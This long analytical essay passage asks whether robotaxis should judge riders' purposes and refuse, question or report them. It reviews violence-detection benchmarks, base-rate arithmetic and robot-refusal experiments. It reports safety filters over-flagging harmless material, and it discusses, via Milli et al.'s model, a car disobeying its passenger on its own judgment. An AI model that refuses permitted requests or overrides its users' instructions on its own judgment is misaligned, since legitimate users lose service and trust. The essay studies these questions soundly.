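Software is much better at recognising violence than at predicting it. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), a survey, describes a system for driverless shuttles that detects screaming, bag snatching, fights and vandalism, and can notify staff. Its developers simulated 13 scenarios and reported up to 96 per cent accuracy. The 46,127 video frames came from only 29 sequences, and neighbouring frames look much alike. The system had to recognise crimes in front of the camera, not predict ones that might happen after the ride.

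Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, tested newer software on 799 clips, mostly from films. In one version, separate programs described the picture, detected objects, labelled sounds and transcribed speech. A language model then used their output to determine whether a security operator needed to look at the clip. This version scored 0.967 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of violent clips that the software flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

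That is a very good score, but it doesn't show how many normal clips the software wrongly flagged. The set contained 499 violent clips and 300 normal ones. If the errors were split evenly between missed violence and false alarms, the software flagged about 16 of the normal clips, or just over 5 per cent. At that rate, a company giving 500,000 rides a week would flag about 27,000 innocent rides each week. Less happens in a real taxi than in a film, so the actual rate could be far lower, but an operator would have to measure it in its own cars.

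The researchers also had two people judge some of the clips. They agreed on 29 of the 30 clips that both saw, and disagreed on one that showed motorcycles closing in on a car. Both were unsure about a clip of threatening stares and a less relevant one of a dead whale exploding. So even people with the full picture and sound had trouble when violence might have been about to start. A man riding quietly to his former wife's house would give them less evidence of his intent than a threatening stare.

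Sound helps detect some crimes much more than others. Where a human rater had relied on sound, an automatic tagger picked up a violence-related noise in 76 per cent of the shooting segments but only 11 per cent of the segments showing abuse, which restraining orders are often meant to prevent.

Models have also become better at explaining what is harmful about a video. In mid-2025, *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* found that most of the models it tested scored below 20 per cent at spotting hidden unsafe content. A year later, on a different test, *V-DEAL* reported that six models at least partly identified the harmful intent in 82 to 96 per cent of their responses. All 300 videos in that test were harmful, so it could not measure how often the models raise false alarms.

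A model can catch nearly everything by raising the alarm nearly all the time. In *VESSI* (2026), a study of surveillance software, one model gave at least one positive answer on 99 per cent of the videos, but also answered yes on 83 per cent of individual frames. *VESSI* warns that models with many detections may also have many false positives.

Harmless material that looks dangerous is especially hard for safety filters to classify. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compared six filters on 428 harmless pairs of images and text, in which the image or the words might seem unsafe alone. The best filter flagged 42.52 per cent of the pairs. The rate would be much lower for ordinary conversation, but a passenger's joke about murder is also harmless material that looks dangerous.

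More sensors don't always help either. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) compared models' estimates of the share of videos containing conflict with the 33 per cent found by human coders. The median model's estimate was 16 percentage points too high with full video, but only one point too low with just a transcript. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) lists the "Unsupported Harm Leap", in which a model infers harm without enough evidence, as a recurring error.

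A system that correctly detects a crime may still get its type wrong. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025), the best model without special training identified the type of crime in surveillance footage with 65.31 per cent accuracy, and models confused shoplifting with robbery and burglary. In the getaway case, an operator would want to know whether the passenger had shoplifted a pair of shorts or robbed a cashier. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that models without special training did worse on one set of surveillance videos than on another, so an error rate measured in a laboratory may not hold in a taxi.

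Judging intent directly is harder still. *Text Takes Over* (2025) examines how models infer intent from speech and video. In one of its examples, a model answered that the speaker might be persuading someone, sharing a joke or just chatting, an answer that would be right for many taxi passengers.

Software might also choose the wrong response. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tested three models on 210 requests involving images. For each request, a model had to allow it, warn the user, send it for review or refuse it. The models made between 72 and 78 errors, only modestly fewer than the 91 that would have resulted from allowing every request. One model issued 66 warnings, though only 36 requests called for one.

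### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robotaxi company gives 10 million trips, and that on 10 of them the passenger means to hurt somebody. Its software detects 90 per cent of the harmful trips and flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. The results would be roughly these:

| | Harmful trips | Innocent trips |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,990 |
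| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |

The software would flag about 10,009 trips, of which nine would be harmful. It would wrongly flag only one innocent trip in a thousand, but more than 99.9 per cent of its flags would be wrong because there are a million times as many innocent trips as harmful ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of figures. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of harmful trips that the software detects and *f* the share of innocent trips that it flags. Out of all trips, a fraction *tb* are harmful and flagged, and a fraction *f*(1 − *b*) are innocent and flagged. The chance *p* that a flag is right is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

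*p* = *tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is one in a million, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so *p* is about 0.0009.

Waymo now gives more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). At 500,000 a week, it would reach 10 million rides in less than five months, and the software in the example would produce about 500 false flags a week, or 70 a day, and one correct flag roughly every two weeks. Most of the false flags would come from California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026. That would mean about 1,500 false flags in the state in one month. An employee who had to review every flag would soon learn that flagged passengers are almost always innocent, and might well clear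 a guilty one.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. If the software caught all ten harmful trips instead of nine, it would add only one correct flag to the 10,000 wrong ones. For even half the flags to be right, the software could flag only nine innocent trips in 10 million. None of the error rates reported for current video models comes close to that.

A second check is a more practical way to reduce false alarms. Suppose an employee reviews every flag, clears 99 per cent of the innocent riders and keeps the flags on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. About eight true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so *p* would rise to about 7.5 per cent. But this assumes that the employee has evidence the software lacked. If she watches the same ambiguous video, she may make the same mistake.

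The base rate in the example is a guess, and *p* is very sensitive to it. If 1,000 of the 10 million trips were harmful instead of 10, about 8 per cent of flags would be right. An operator could also raise the base rate by counting more kinds of trips as harmful, such as a shoplifter's ride home. Its flags would then be right more often, but mostly about trips involving much less serious harm.

### When acting on a flag does more good than harm

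A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings although most alarms are false. It depends on what the operator does about the flag. The comparison used earlier for refusing a ride works for any response if *q*, the chance that the response prevents the harm, replaces *d*. (Other taxis keep *q* low for a refusal.) With *H* as the harm and *C* as the cost to an innocent rider, the operator should act when

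*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Among the flagged trips in the example, there are about 1,100 innocent riders for each dangerous one. If acting always prevented the harm, it would be worthwhile only if *H* were more than about 1,100 times *C*. If it worked one time in ten, *H* would have to be more than about 11,000 times *C*. The refusal that was clearly worthwhile earlier, with *H* at 10,000 times *C*, would then fall just short.

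A question may pass the test when a refusal fails it, because a question bothers an innocent rider so little. In the next table, the unit of harm is the annoyance of answering one needless question. A wrongly refused ride counts as 100 units, and a mistaken police call counts as 10,000 because it can end with officers pointing guns at an innocent person. All the figures for *C* and *q* are invented.

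| Response | Cost to an innocent rider, *C* | Chance of preventing the harm, *q* | *H* must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 0.05 | 22,000 |
| Refusal | 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 million |
| Police call | 10,000 | 0.5 | 22 million |

If an attack is as bad as a million needless questions, only asking the question is justified. Over the 10 million trips, the company would ask 10,000 innocent people a slightly annoying question and have a reasonable chance of deterring one of the nine attackers. Calling the police is ten times as likely as asking the question to stop an attacker, but it is far too harmful to do to 10,000 innocent people.

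False alarms would be rare for any one rider. Somebody who takes 500 rides a year would get a needless question about once every two years if the errors were random, though they would probably fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A needless refusal could be serious even at that rate, because it might come on a night when the rider was trying to get away from somebody.

If *H* is large enough, the rule permits almost any response, however small *p* is. An operator that considered preventing one killing as important as avoiding 100 million needless questions could call the police on everyone in the example. To avoid this, the operator would have to estimate small harms to thousands of people as carefully as one terrible harm, and include the effects of so many mistaken calls on everyone else who needs the police.

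The rule also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as harm. In the clinic case, even if the software judged almost every passenger's purpose correctly, the state that penalises the treatment would count preventing the visit as a benefit, while the patient would count it as a harm.

The rule also gives no weight to complicity. Avoiding complicity is a reason to set a lower threshold for refusing than the rule does, at least when the operator has good evidence about the particular passenger, but it is a poor reason to turn people away when 99.9 per cent of flags are wrong.

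### An overheard threat and an out-of-date court order

A spoken threat is better evidence than a video flag, so more responses pass. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one dangerous passenger in ten says what he is going to do, that one innocent passenger in 100,000 says something similar, and that the car hears every word correctly. Ten million trips would then include one real threat and about 100 empty ones, so *p* would be about 1 per cent. That is 11 times as high as in the earlier example, but the software would miss nine of the ten attackers.

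With the costs in the table, *H* would then have to exceed 2,000 for a question, 100,000 for a refusal and two million for a police call. If *H* is a million, as before, it exceeds the thresholds for the question and the refusal but not for the police call. If the passenger names the person he wants to hurt and explains how he will do it, and one such threat in ten is serious, the threshold for calling the police drops to 180,000, which *H* would exceed.

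These results assume that the car's software recognizes speech correctly. If it also misheard an innocent remark as a threat on one ride in 10,000, it would add 1,000 false flags, and *p* would fall back to about 0.1 per cent. That is a good reason to have an employee listen to the remark before anyone refuses the trip, but passengers might mind the loss of privacy more than the occasional refusal.

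In the restraining order case, the operator flags a trip only when a rider named in an order asks to go to the address in that order, so it doesn't have to pick out one dangerous man from a million passengers. That makes *p* the chance that the order is still in force and applies to this rider at this address. The most likely mistake is an outdated record. The court may have lifted the order, or the woman may have moved.

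Suppose nine out of ten matches are correct, so there is one innocent rider for every nine who are breaching an order. Even if a refusal prevents only one breach in ten, it passes the test as long as a breach is at least slightly more harmful than a wrongly refused ride. If half the records were stale, a breach would have to be ten times as harmful, which still seems a fair estimate when a woman has gone to court to keep the rider away. This counts only the harm of the breach itself, because the record doesn't show that he means to attack her. An operator shouldn't treat a 90 per cent chance of a breach as a 90 per cent chance of violence.

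Unlike a random error, a stale record also affects the same person every time. If a couple have reconciled, the court has lifted the order and the man has moved back in, the car will refuse every evening to take him home until somebody corrects the record. The operator needs to store the order's expiry date, check with the court for changes and give the man somebody to call, because a better model of his intentions would not fix the problem.

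### When a robot should disobey its own user

A car might also disobey a passenger because it has a better idea of what he wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse this possibility mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They start with two everyday judgements, that a car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, and that it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

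In their model, a person repeatedly tells a robot what to do, and the robot decides each time whether to obey. They want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much she values its various features. For a choice of route, these features might be the time, the price and the view. The reward from an action *a* in a situation *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = θᵀφ(*s*, *a*)

where φ lists the action's features and θ lists the weights she gives them. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

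The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. In the simplified version of the model, the probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(*R*/β), so she almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders are nearly random when β is very large.

An obedient robot does whatever a person orders. Another robot estimates her preferences, θ, from her orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. Milli and colleagues define this robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra expected reward from acting this way instead of following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

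"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of a person, if it makes the best use of that person's orders, never does worse on average than an obedient robot. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational. For example, if a passenger has chosen the fastest route on 100 rides and then orders a detour through a traffic jam, the car may be right to think she pressed the wrong button. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by correcting them, but it also learns what they want more slowly because their orders are less informative.

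A wrong model of what the passenger cares about can reverse this result. Suppose she orders the coast road because she likes the sea, but the car's model includes only time and price. Neither explains choosing a slower, more expensive road, so the car treats her order as a mistake and takes the motorway. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than those that always obeyed.

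The researchers therefore propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten or so orders while checking whether its own method would have led it to obey. They recommend an estimation method that chooses the weights that make the person's order most likely. A robot using this method should nearly always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

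This suits the case of the intoxicated rider quite well. If he mumbles the address of a flat he left two years ago, a car with his current address stored might serve him better by suggesting that address instead. The suggestion could still be wrong, since he may be visiting a friend in the old building.

The model doesn't justify refusing a man who wants to hurt someone, because it assumes that the robot and its user both want what serves the user's own interests. A car that only got better at working out what the man in the restraining order case wants might notice that his former wife has moved and offer to take him to her new address. As with the guide robot, protecting her would require a wider goal. The man doesn't share that goal, so the proof that a disobedient robot does better would no longer apply.

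The warning about missing features still seems relevant. A car whose model includes stalkers but not shared custody will flag too many fathers as stalkers. The proposed trial period would not reveal this, because it counts frequent disagreement with a person's orders as a sign that the robot is wrong, when disagreement with a dangerous passenger may mean that the car is right.

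## Asking the passenger a question

With the invented figures used earlier, asking a question was the only response to an ordinary flag that did more good than harm. That result depended on treating a needless question as a small annoyance, which is fair for only some questions.

A question may clarify the passenger's instruction ("Which entrance?"), check on his welfare ("Do you need help?") or challenge his purpose ("Why are you going there?").

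### What an answer is worth

When the car asks a clarifying question, such as which entrance a passenger wants, he has every reason to answer truthfully, because a lie would only leave him at the wrong one. If he doesn't answer, the car can pick the nearest entrance. Dangerous passengers have the same reason to tell the truth as harmless ones, so the car learns nothing from the answer about what a passenger means to do inside.

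Robotaxi staff already make welfare checks, mostly on people who have fallen asleep. Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* reports that remote assistants first try to wake these passengers by yelling through the speakers, and often call 911 if that fails. Only 3 per cent of such calls end with a passenger needing to go to hospital. In Austin, emergency services recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to a local commander quoted in Off the Kuff's *The sleeper problem*. The Independent reports that when a San Francisco woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to hospital, the support team detected "unusual activity", called to check on her and alerted 911.

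Silence is useful evidence in a welfare check, because a passenger who is awake and well will nearly always answer. In the intoxicated rider case, a slurred "I'm fine" is also useful evidence for the employee. But people sometimes lie about their welfare, out of embarrassment or because someone they fear is sitting next to them.

A question about purpose gets the least reliable answers, because a passenger who means harm will usually deny it. A refusal to answer is hardly better evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 per cent of innocent passengers and 10 per cent of dangerous ones refuse to say why they are going somewhere. Of the 10,009 flagged passengers in the earlier example, about 500 innocent people and one attacker would refuse.

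The question can still do some good. A passenger might give an answer the operator can check, or point out that the software misheard him. Someone who realises he has been noticed might also give up his plan, though the 5 per cent chance assumed earlier was only a guess.

### How a clarifying question can sound like agreement

Clarifying questions can mislead the listener, although they look like the safest of the three. Tom Williams and Ryan Blake Jackson, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, noticed that robots tend to ask them as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before running anything like Briggs and Scheutz's test of permissibility. If somebody tells such a robot to run over Sean, it may ask which Sean, and the listener can't tell that its moral rules might prevent it from running over anybody.

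Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and rate how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). The participants then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. Their average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.8, and their rating of how permissible the robot would consider it rose from 3.1 to 4.6.

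Everyone in that experiment read the same exchange, so the ratings might have changed just because people answered the same questions twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, therefore added a comparison group. Of 60 new participants, 31 imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and 29 imagined telling it to inspect the computer. The robot asked "left or right" in both cases, but the ratings rose more in the destruction group.

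*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. One group saw a person ask Pepper to knock over the computer, and the other saw a person ask it to inspect the computer. In both cases, Pepper asked which computer the person meant. Participants' own ratings of how permissible it would be to knock over a computer rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the command to knock it over, a large effect. So did their ratings of what Pepper would consider permissible.

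Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request, rather than the robot's reply, might have caused the change. Someone who hears a researcher casually ask a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that the computer doesn't matter much. The comparison group can't rule this out, because nobody in it heard a bad command.

### Checking each meaning before asking

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) explains the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People expect one another to ask only for information that is relevant and needed. When a robot asks which computer to knock over, listeners assume that it might knock one over, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant.

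Their remedy is for the robot to check every possible meaning of a command before it replies. If someone says "Get the vase" and there are two vases, the software simulates fetching each one in a temporary copy of what it knows about the world. It rules out a meaning if the action is forbidden, would lead to a forbidden state or can't be done. If several meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and goes ahead. If none remain, it explains what is wrong with each.

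To test this, they showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, a worker who is alone in the office decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it uses the new method and replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the second video rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They also considered it less permissible for the robot to do as he asked, and were more inclined to think the robot shared this view.

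This experiment largely removes the doubt about the earlier one, because both groups heard the same request and only the reply differed. But nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the question may have weakened people's objection to stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. The first video also ends before the robot would have refused to steal whichever box the worker chose. Jackson and Williams doubt that showing this refusal would have removed the difference, because a robot that won't steal the green box might still steal the red one.

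The remedy would suit a car whose operator has a court order on file but, like the five tests, it wouldn't work without that record. Suppose a man says "Take me to Anna's" and has saved the addresses of two Annas, one of whom he may not approach. If the car asked which Anna he meant, it would seem willing to help him breach the order. Under the remedy, the car would check the order first, leave out the forbidden address, and say it was assuming he meant the other Anna.

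### How forceful a refusal should be

The wording of a refusal matters too. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either to give him a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper either asks a pointed question, such as whether the student is sure he should be asking, or rebukes him by calling the request wrong. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply.

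Participants thought the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and it made them like the robot less. For the wallet, they thought the rebuke about right, and there was weak evidence that they found the question too mild. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, and that a robot in doubt should choose the gentler wording. Which reply participants heard didn't affect how permissible they considered each request. The researchers suggest this is because neither reply implied that Pepper would comply. So a robot can ask about a bad request without seeming to agree to it, provided that the question isn't about how to carry it out.

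A robot may also have several reasons to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 people videos in which someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and, for each, chose the one they preferred of four refusals, for 291 choices in total. In 132 choices, the preferred refusal gave only the moral reason, and in 126 it added that the robot would probably fail. In 20 it gave no reason, and in 13 it gave only the robot's inability. The preferences hardly varied with what was in the cup or how difficult the action was.

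An operator that has blocked an address because of a court order might prefer to tell the passenger that the address is "temporarily unavailable". Few of these participants would have approved of that excuse, but they were onlookers and didn't have to consider that giving the true reason might reveal to a stalker where his victim lives.

### From a laboratory robot to a car

All these participants were Americans recruited online who read about robots or watched short videos of them. They gave their opinions right afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do. Jackson and Williams say it is unknown whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect. A car falls between Siri and Pepper, because it moves around but has no face or arms.

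The participants were also judging other people's requests or imagining their own, whereas a passenger has paid for a ride and wants to get somewhere. He may care less about making a good impression on the car than a student playing Battleship would. The experiments are most relevant when he has said aloud that he wants to hurt someone, because the car is then responding to something as explicit as "steal the cash box."

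Suppose a passenger on his way to Elm Street says he is going to break Danny's jaw, and the pin he placed on the map lies between two houses. The car might ask whether he wants number 14 or number 16, and thank him when he says 14. It can now take him to Danny's door, and it has said nothing to suggest that anyone objects to the attack. A taxi driver who heard the threat and asked only for the house number would sound like an accomplice.

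In the other version, the car says, "You said you were going to break Danny's jaw. I can't take you there to hurt him. Did you mean it?" The passenger might explain that Danny is his brother and has just beaten him at squash, or he might tell the car to mind its own business. A dangerous man could say either, so the operator still doesn't know whether Danny is safe. But the passenger now knows that the car heard him and won't knowingly help. The car also gives its moral reason, which most of Hanson's participants wanted, without rebuking a man who may have been joking.

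If the software ruled out only Danny's house as a destination, Jackson and Williams's remedy would produce neither version. Number 16, next door, would still be acceptable, so the car would announce that it was assuming he meant number 16 and take him there. Jackson and Williams accept that people don't always deserve the benefit of the doubt, and suggest asking for confirmation where a wrong assumption could do harm, but this passenger would confirm. To avoid the mistake, the software would have to treat the threat as a reason to reconsider the whole trip.

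### What Waymo's assistant can discuss

Some of Waymo's cars can now hold a conversation, but they probably couldn't question a passenger about his destination. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces an assistant based on Google's Gemini model for the Ojai, a vehicle designed for ride-hailing. The assistant can adjust the cabin, give information about the journey and Waymo, and answer general questions, such as where to find good coffee. A passenger can ask it to have the car pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route. It runs separately from the driving software and, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), stays inactive until the passenger engages it. It would therefore miss a threat he made to a friend on the phone before pressing its icon.

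Before the assistant launched, Jane Manchun Wong found more than 1,200 lines of instructions for it in the code of Waymo's app (Wong, 2025, *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*). Under these instructions, the assistant asks a clarifying question when a request is vague. If a passenger says the car is stuffy, for example, it offers to change the temperature or the fan speed. It may not ask for personal information and must decline illegal or dangerous content. In an emergency, it directs the passenger to the Support button or 911. Waymo may have changed these rules since, because the released version can request a stop, which these instructions didn't allow.

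An assistant that followed these rules could ask a passenger to clarify an instruction but could hardly challenge the reason for the trip. Asking a woman why she is going to a clinic would very likely count as asking for personal information. If a passenger told the assistant that he was going to break Danny's jaw, it would probably give its scripted reply that it can't help with requests of that nature. The rules also forbid it to repeat inappropriate words, which seems to rule out the second version of the exchange. The car would continue to Elm Street unless the passenger or an employee intervened.

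### How much a question costs

Asking a clarifying question is usually an easy compromise between driving on and refusing, unless the passenger has just threatened someone. Welfare checks are more intrusive, because an unanswered one can bring an ambulance or the police to a passenger who is only asleep. The intrusion is still easy to justify when the passenger may be seriously ill.

A car that asks why a passenger is making a trip may be asking for private information, and if the question comes through the speakers, everyone in the car hears it. A passenger who depends on the car to get home may feel that she has to reply. The delay is small if the car keeps driving while it asks, but a car that won't set off until it gets an answer is conditionally refusing the trip. In the hospital emergency case, even a short wait could be dangerous, and the only question worth asking before setting off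 is which hospital to go to.

The passenger's answer may also be recorded, which seldom happens when a taxi driver asks a question. Waymo collects what riders tell its support staff by voice, email or chat. Its privacy policy allows the company to use personal information to deal with illegal activity and to disclose that information in response to legal process. Even a record kept briefly could harm a passenger if the police ask for it the next day.

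These harms are greatest in the clinic case. If the car asks the rider why she is going there, an honest answer could become evidence against her in the state that penalises the treatment. A lie could look bad later, and silence might make the operator suspicious. With the figures used earlier, and if an attack is as bad as a million needless questions, asking stops being worthwhile once it is more than about 45 times as bad for an innocent passenger as answering a trivial question. Fear of prosecution surely exceeds that threshold.

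The passenger on his way to Elm Street has less to lose from a question, because he raised the subject himself. Answering whether he meant what he said about Danny would reveal little that he hasn't already said aloud.

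## Privacy, freedom of movement and unequal treatment

A car that never misjudged its passengers would still face objections. It would need to monitor all of them to judge their purposes, and it would overrule adults about where they go and enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones. If it did make mistakes, it might also make more of them about some groups than others.

### Watching every rider to find a few

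The privacy objection is that finding the few dangerous passengers does not justify collecting intimate information from all the harmless ones. Most dangerous passengers behave like everybody else, so software can find them only by assessing every ride. Judging why someone is travelling also takes more intimate information than driving does. A car needs only the address to take a woman to her sister's flat, but to judge why she is going, it would also need information about her and her sister.

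Robotaxi companies already have much of the equipment. Waymo's cars carry up to 29 cameras, according to Michigan Public. Waymo may use riders' information for research, to improve its products and to personalise what they see, including any ads. Its policy sets no fixed period for deleting video and allows the company to keep personal information for as long as is "reasonably necessary" for purposes that include resolving disputes, conducting investigations and preventing fraud. If an employer pays for a ride, Waymo may tell the employer who took it, when, and where it started and ended.

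Cruise, whose robotaxi service General Motors stopped funding in 2024, had similar rules. Cruise's *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* describes three wide-angle ceiling cameras that let a support specialist watch live video during a support call. Cruise recorded sound only during those calls, but it could keep a recording for as long as it needed to settle disputes or enforce its agreements. Amazon's Zoox uses cameras and belt sensors to check that passengers have buckled up before the car moves, according to Blaze Media's *5 violations that will end your self-driving car ride* (2026).

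The companies say less about how they analyse the video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*, Waymo's system appears to monitor passengers continually, and employees may review the footage when it flags something. In April 2025, Waymo denied planning to use its interior cameras to identify individuals or personalise ads, as PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads* reports. Nothing Waymo has published suggests that it uses the cameras to work out why people are travelling.

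Accepting a company's terms may not amount to meaningful consent to all this. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT interviewed by Michigan Public, doubts that passengers learn in full how a company will use their data. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, adds that being alone in a car "makes you think it's private". A friend who shares the ride may never have accepted any terms. Consent also means less when people have no good alternative. In July 2026 only 5 per cent of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car, so most people could still easily refuse the terms, but refusing would become harder if robotaxis replaced ordinary taxis.

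A better reply is that the harm comes from keeping recordings, not from analysing them. The software could run entirely inside the car, look for signs of danger and delete everything else within a second. Employees would then not watch the ride, hackers could not steal the recording later, and courts could not order the company to hand it over. Acquisti points out that privacy-preserving technologies exist and companies could install them.

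Analysis inside the car works well for simple conditions, such as whether a seat belt is fastened, which the car can check without keeping a picture of anybody. It works less well for judging a passenger's purpose, partly because a car that deletes everything can't compare tonight's trip with last month's. A flag is also of little use unless somebody outside the car sees it. An employee who reviews flagged trips needs the video or the words that caused the flag, and nearly all the passengers she reviews will be innocent. Analysis inside the car does reduce the harm, because she sees far fewer people than if she watched every ride, but the recordings that are kept are the ones in which innocent people look most suspicious.

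Deletion can also hurt the passenger. If a car mishears him, refuses the trip and erases what he said, he cannot show that the car was wrong. It might be better to keep flagged recordings for a few weeks and give the passenger a copy. Waymo already promises Quebec residents something similar. It will tell them if it makes a decision about them by automated processing alone, and they can ask what information it used and have it corrected.

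Passengers would also have to trust the company not to change the design. Waymo's older help page *Cameras inside the car* says the cabin microphones are active only when the passenger is on a call with support. The current policy also allows recording when a passenger chooses to turn the microphones on. That change is harmless, but Waymo only had to update a web page to make it. People who know that software is listening may also talk less freely, even if it deletes what they say immediately.

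The privacy objection is much weaker against a list of addresses that court orders bar particular passengers from visiting. The company can check a passenger's account and destination against the list without a camera or microphone. The woman an order protects loses the most privacy, because the taxi company now has her address on file.

### Overruling the passenger

People who object on grounds of autonomy argue that adults are entitled to decide where they go, and that a car's designers have no authority to overrule them by making it refuse a lawful destination. The philosopher Jason Millar made a similar argument about crashes in The Conversation. He imagines a car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a tunnel, when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar is more interested in who should decide than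 in which choice is right. Doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and he thinks designers should likewise leave deeply personal moral questions to the person in the car or risk "paternalism by design".

The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a patient who turns down chemotherapy risks only her own life, whereas Millar's passenger is also deciding whether a child dies. Paternalism means overruling people for their own good, so the charge fits best when only the passenger is at risk. If the man in the intoxicated rider case asks to go to another bar, refusing him would be paternalistic, and an operator would need a very good reason, such as signs that he is seriously ill. Refusing to take a man to a house where he has said he will hurt somebody isn't paternalistic, because it is for the other person's benefit. It still restricts him, so it needs a justification,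 but a different one.

Age complicates this a little, since most people accept some paternalism towards children. Few parents would accept having their own trips tracked, but Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* reports that Waymo pitched its teen accounts to parents who wanted to give their children more autonomy and still track their trips.

Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, examines route planning and criticizes other writers on autonomy and driverless cars for concentrating on crashes. He uses the philosopher John Danaher's three conditions for autonomy: a person must be able to choose sensible ways to achieve her goals, have an adequate range of options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. A car that plans its own route helps with the first two, since it can take her by the quickest road to a hospital she has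 never visited. It can threaten the third if, for example, the company sends her past certain shops because they paid for advertising.

Refusing a destination restricts a passenger more than choosing a bad route does, because she doesn't arrive. It takes away an option and pressures her to change her plans. Fossa notes that people who can't drive, such as many disabled and elderly people, stand to benefit most from full automation. A refusal also harms them most, because they can't drive themselves instead.

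Fossa's partial remedy is to let users set their own preferences, though he admits that preferences shift. A woman may not want to travel through a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but will gladly do so on the way to hospital. Letting users set preferences could also partly solve the problem of paternalism. If a man trying to stop gambling asked the company to block the casino, the car would be enforcing his own decision. Someone would still have to decide what the car should do if he changed his mind.

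Fossa doesn't think autonomy always comes first. He accepts that reducing congestion or pollution might justify giving users less control over routes. If those goals can outweigh a passenger's preference, then presumably the safety of a woman protected by a court order can too. But a different route may only delay a passenger by a few minutes, and Fossa's argument can't simply be extended to refusing the trip. Fossa also assumes that users own their cars, and says shared cars would need a separate discussion.

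### Whether stopping a wrongful act violates autonomy

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) gives a more radical answer to the objection. He holds that an action must rest on a coherent set of reasons, and that unethical behaviour never does. Someone who lies for convenience, for example, must accept that everyone else may do the same, but then nobody would believe him and the lie would fail. On this view, unethical behaviour isn't an exercise of agency, so preventing it by force takes away no autonomy.

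Hooker adds that the coercion must be minimal, meaning that it may prevent only the unethical behaviour. If a man is about to mug someone, a bystander can grab his arm. But the bystander can't tie up and gag a man to keep him from falsifying his tax return, because that would also stop him from doing many innocent things.

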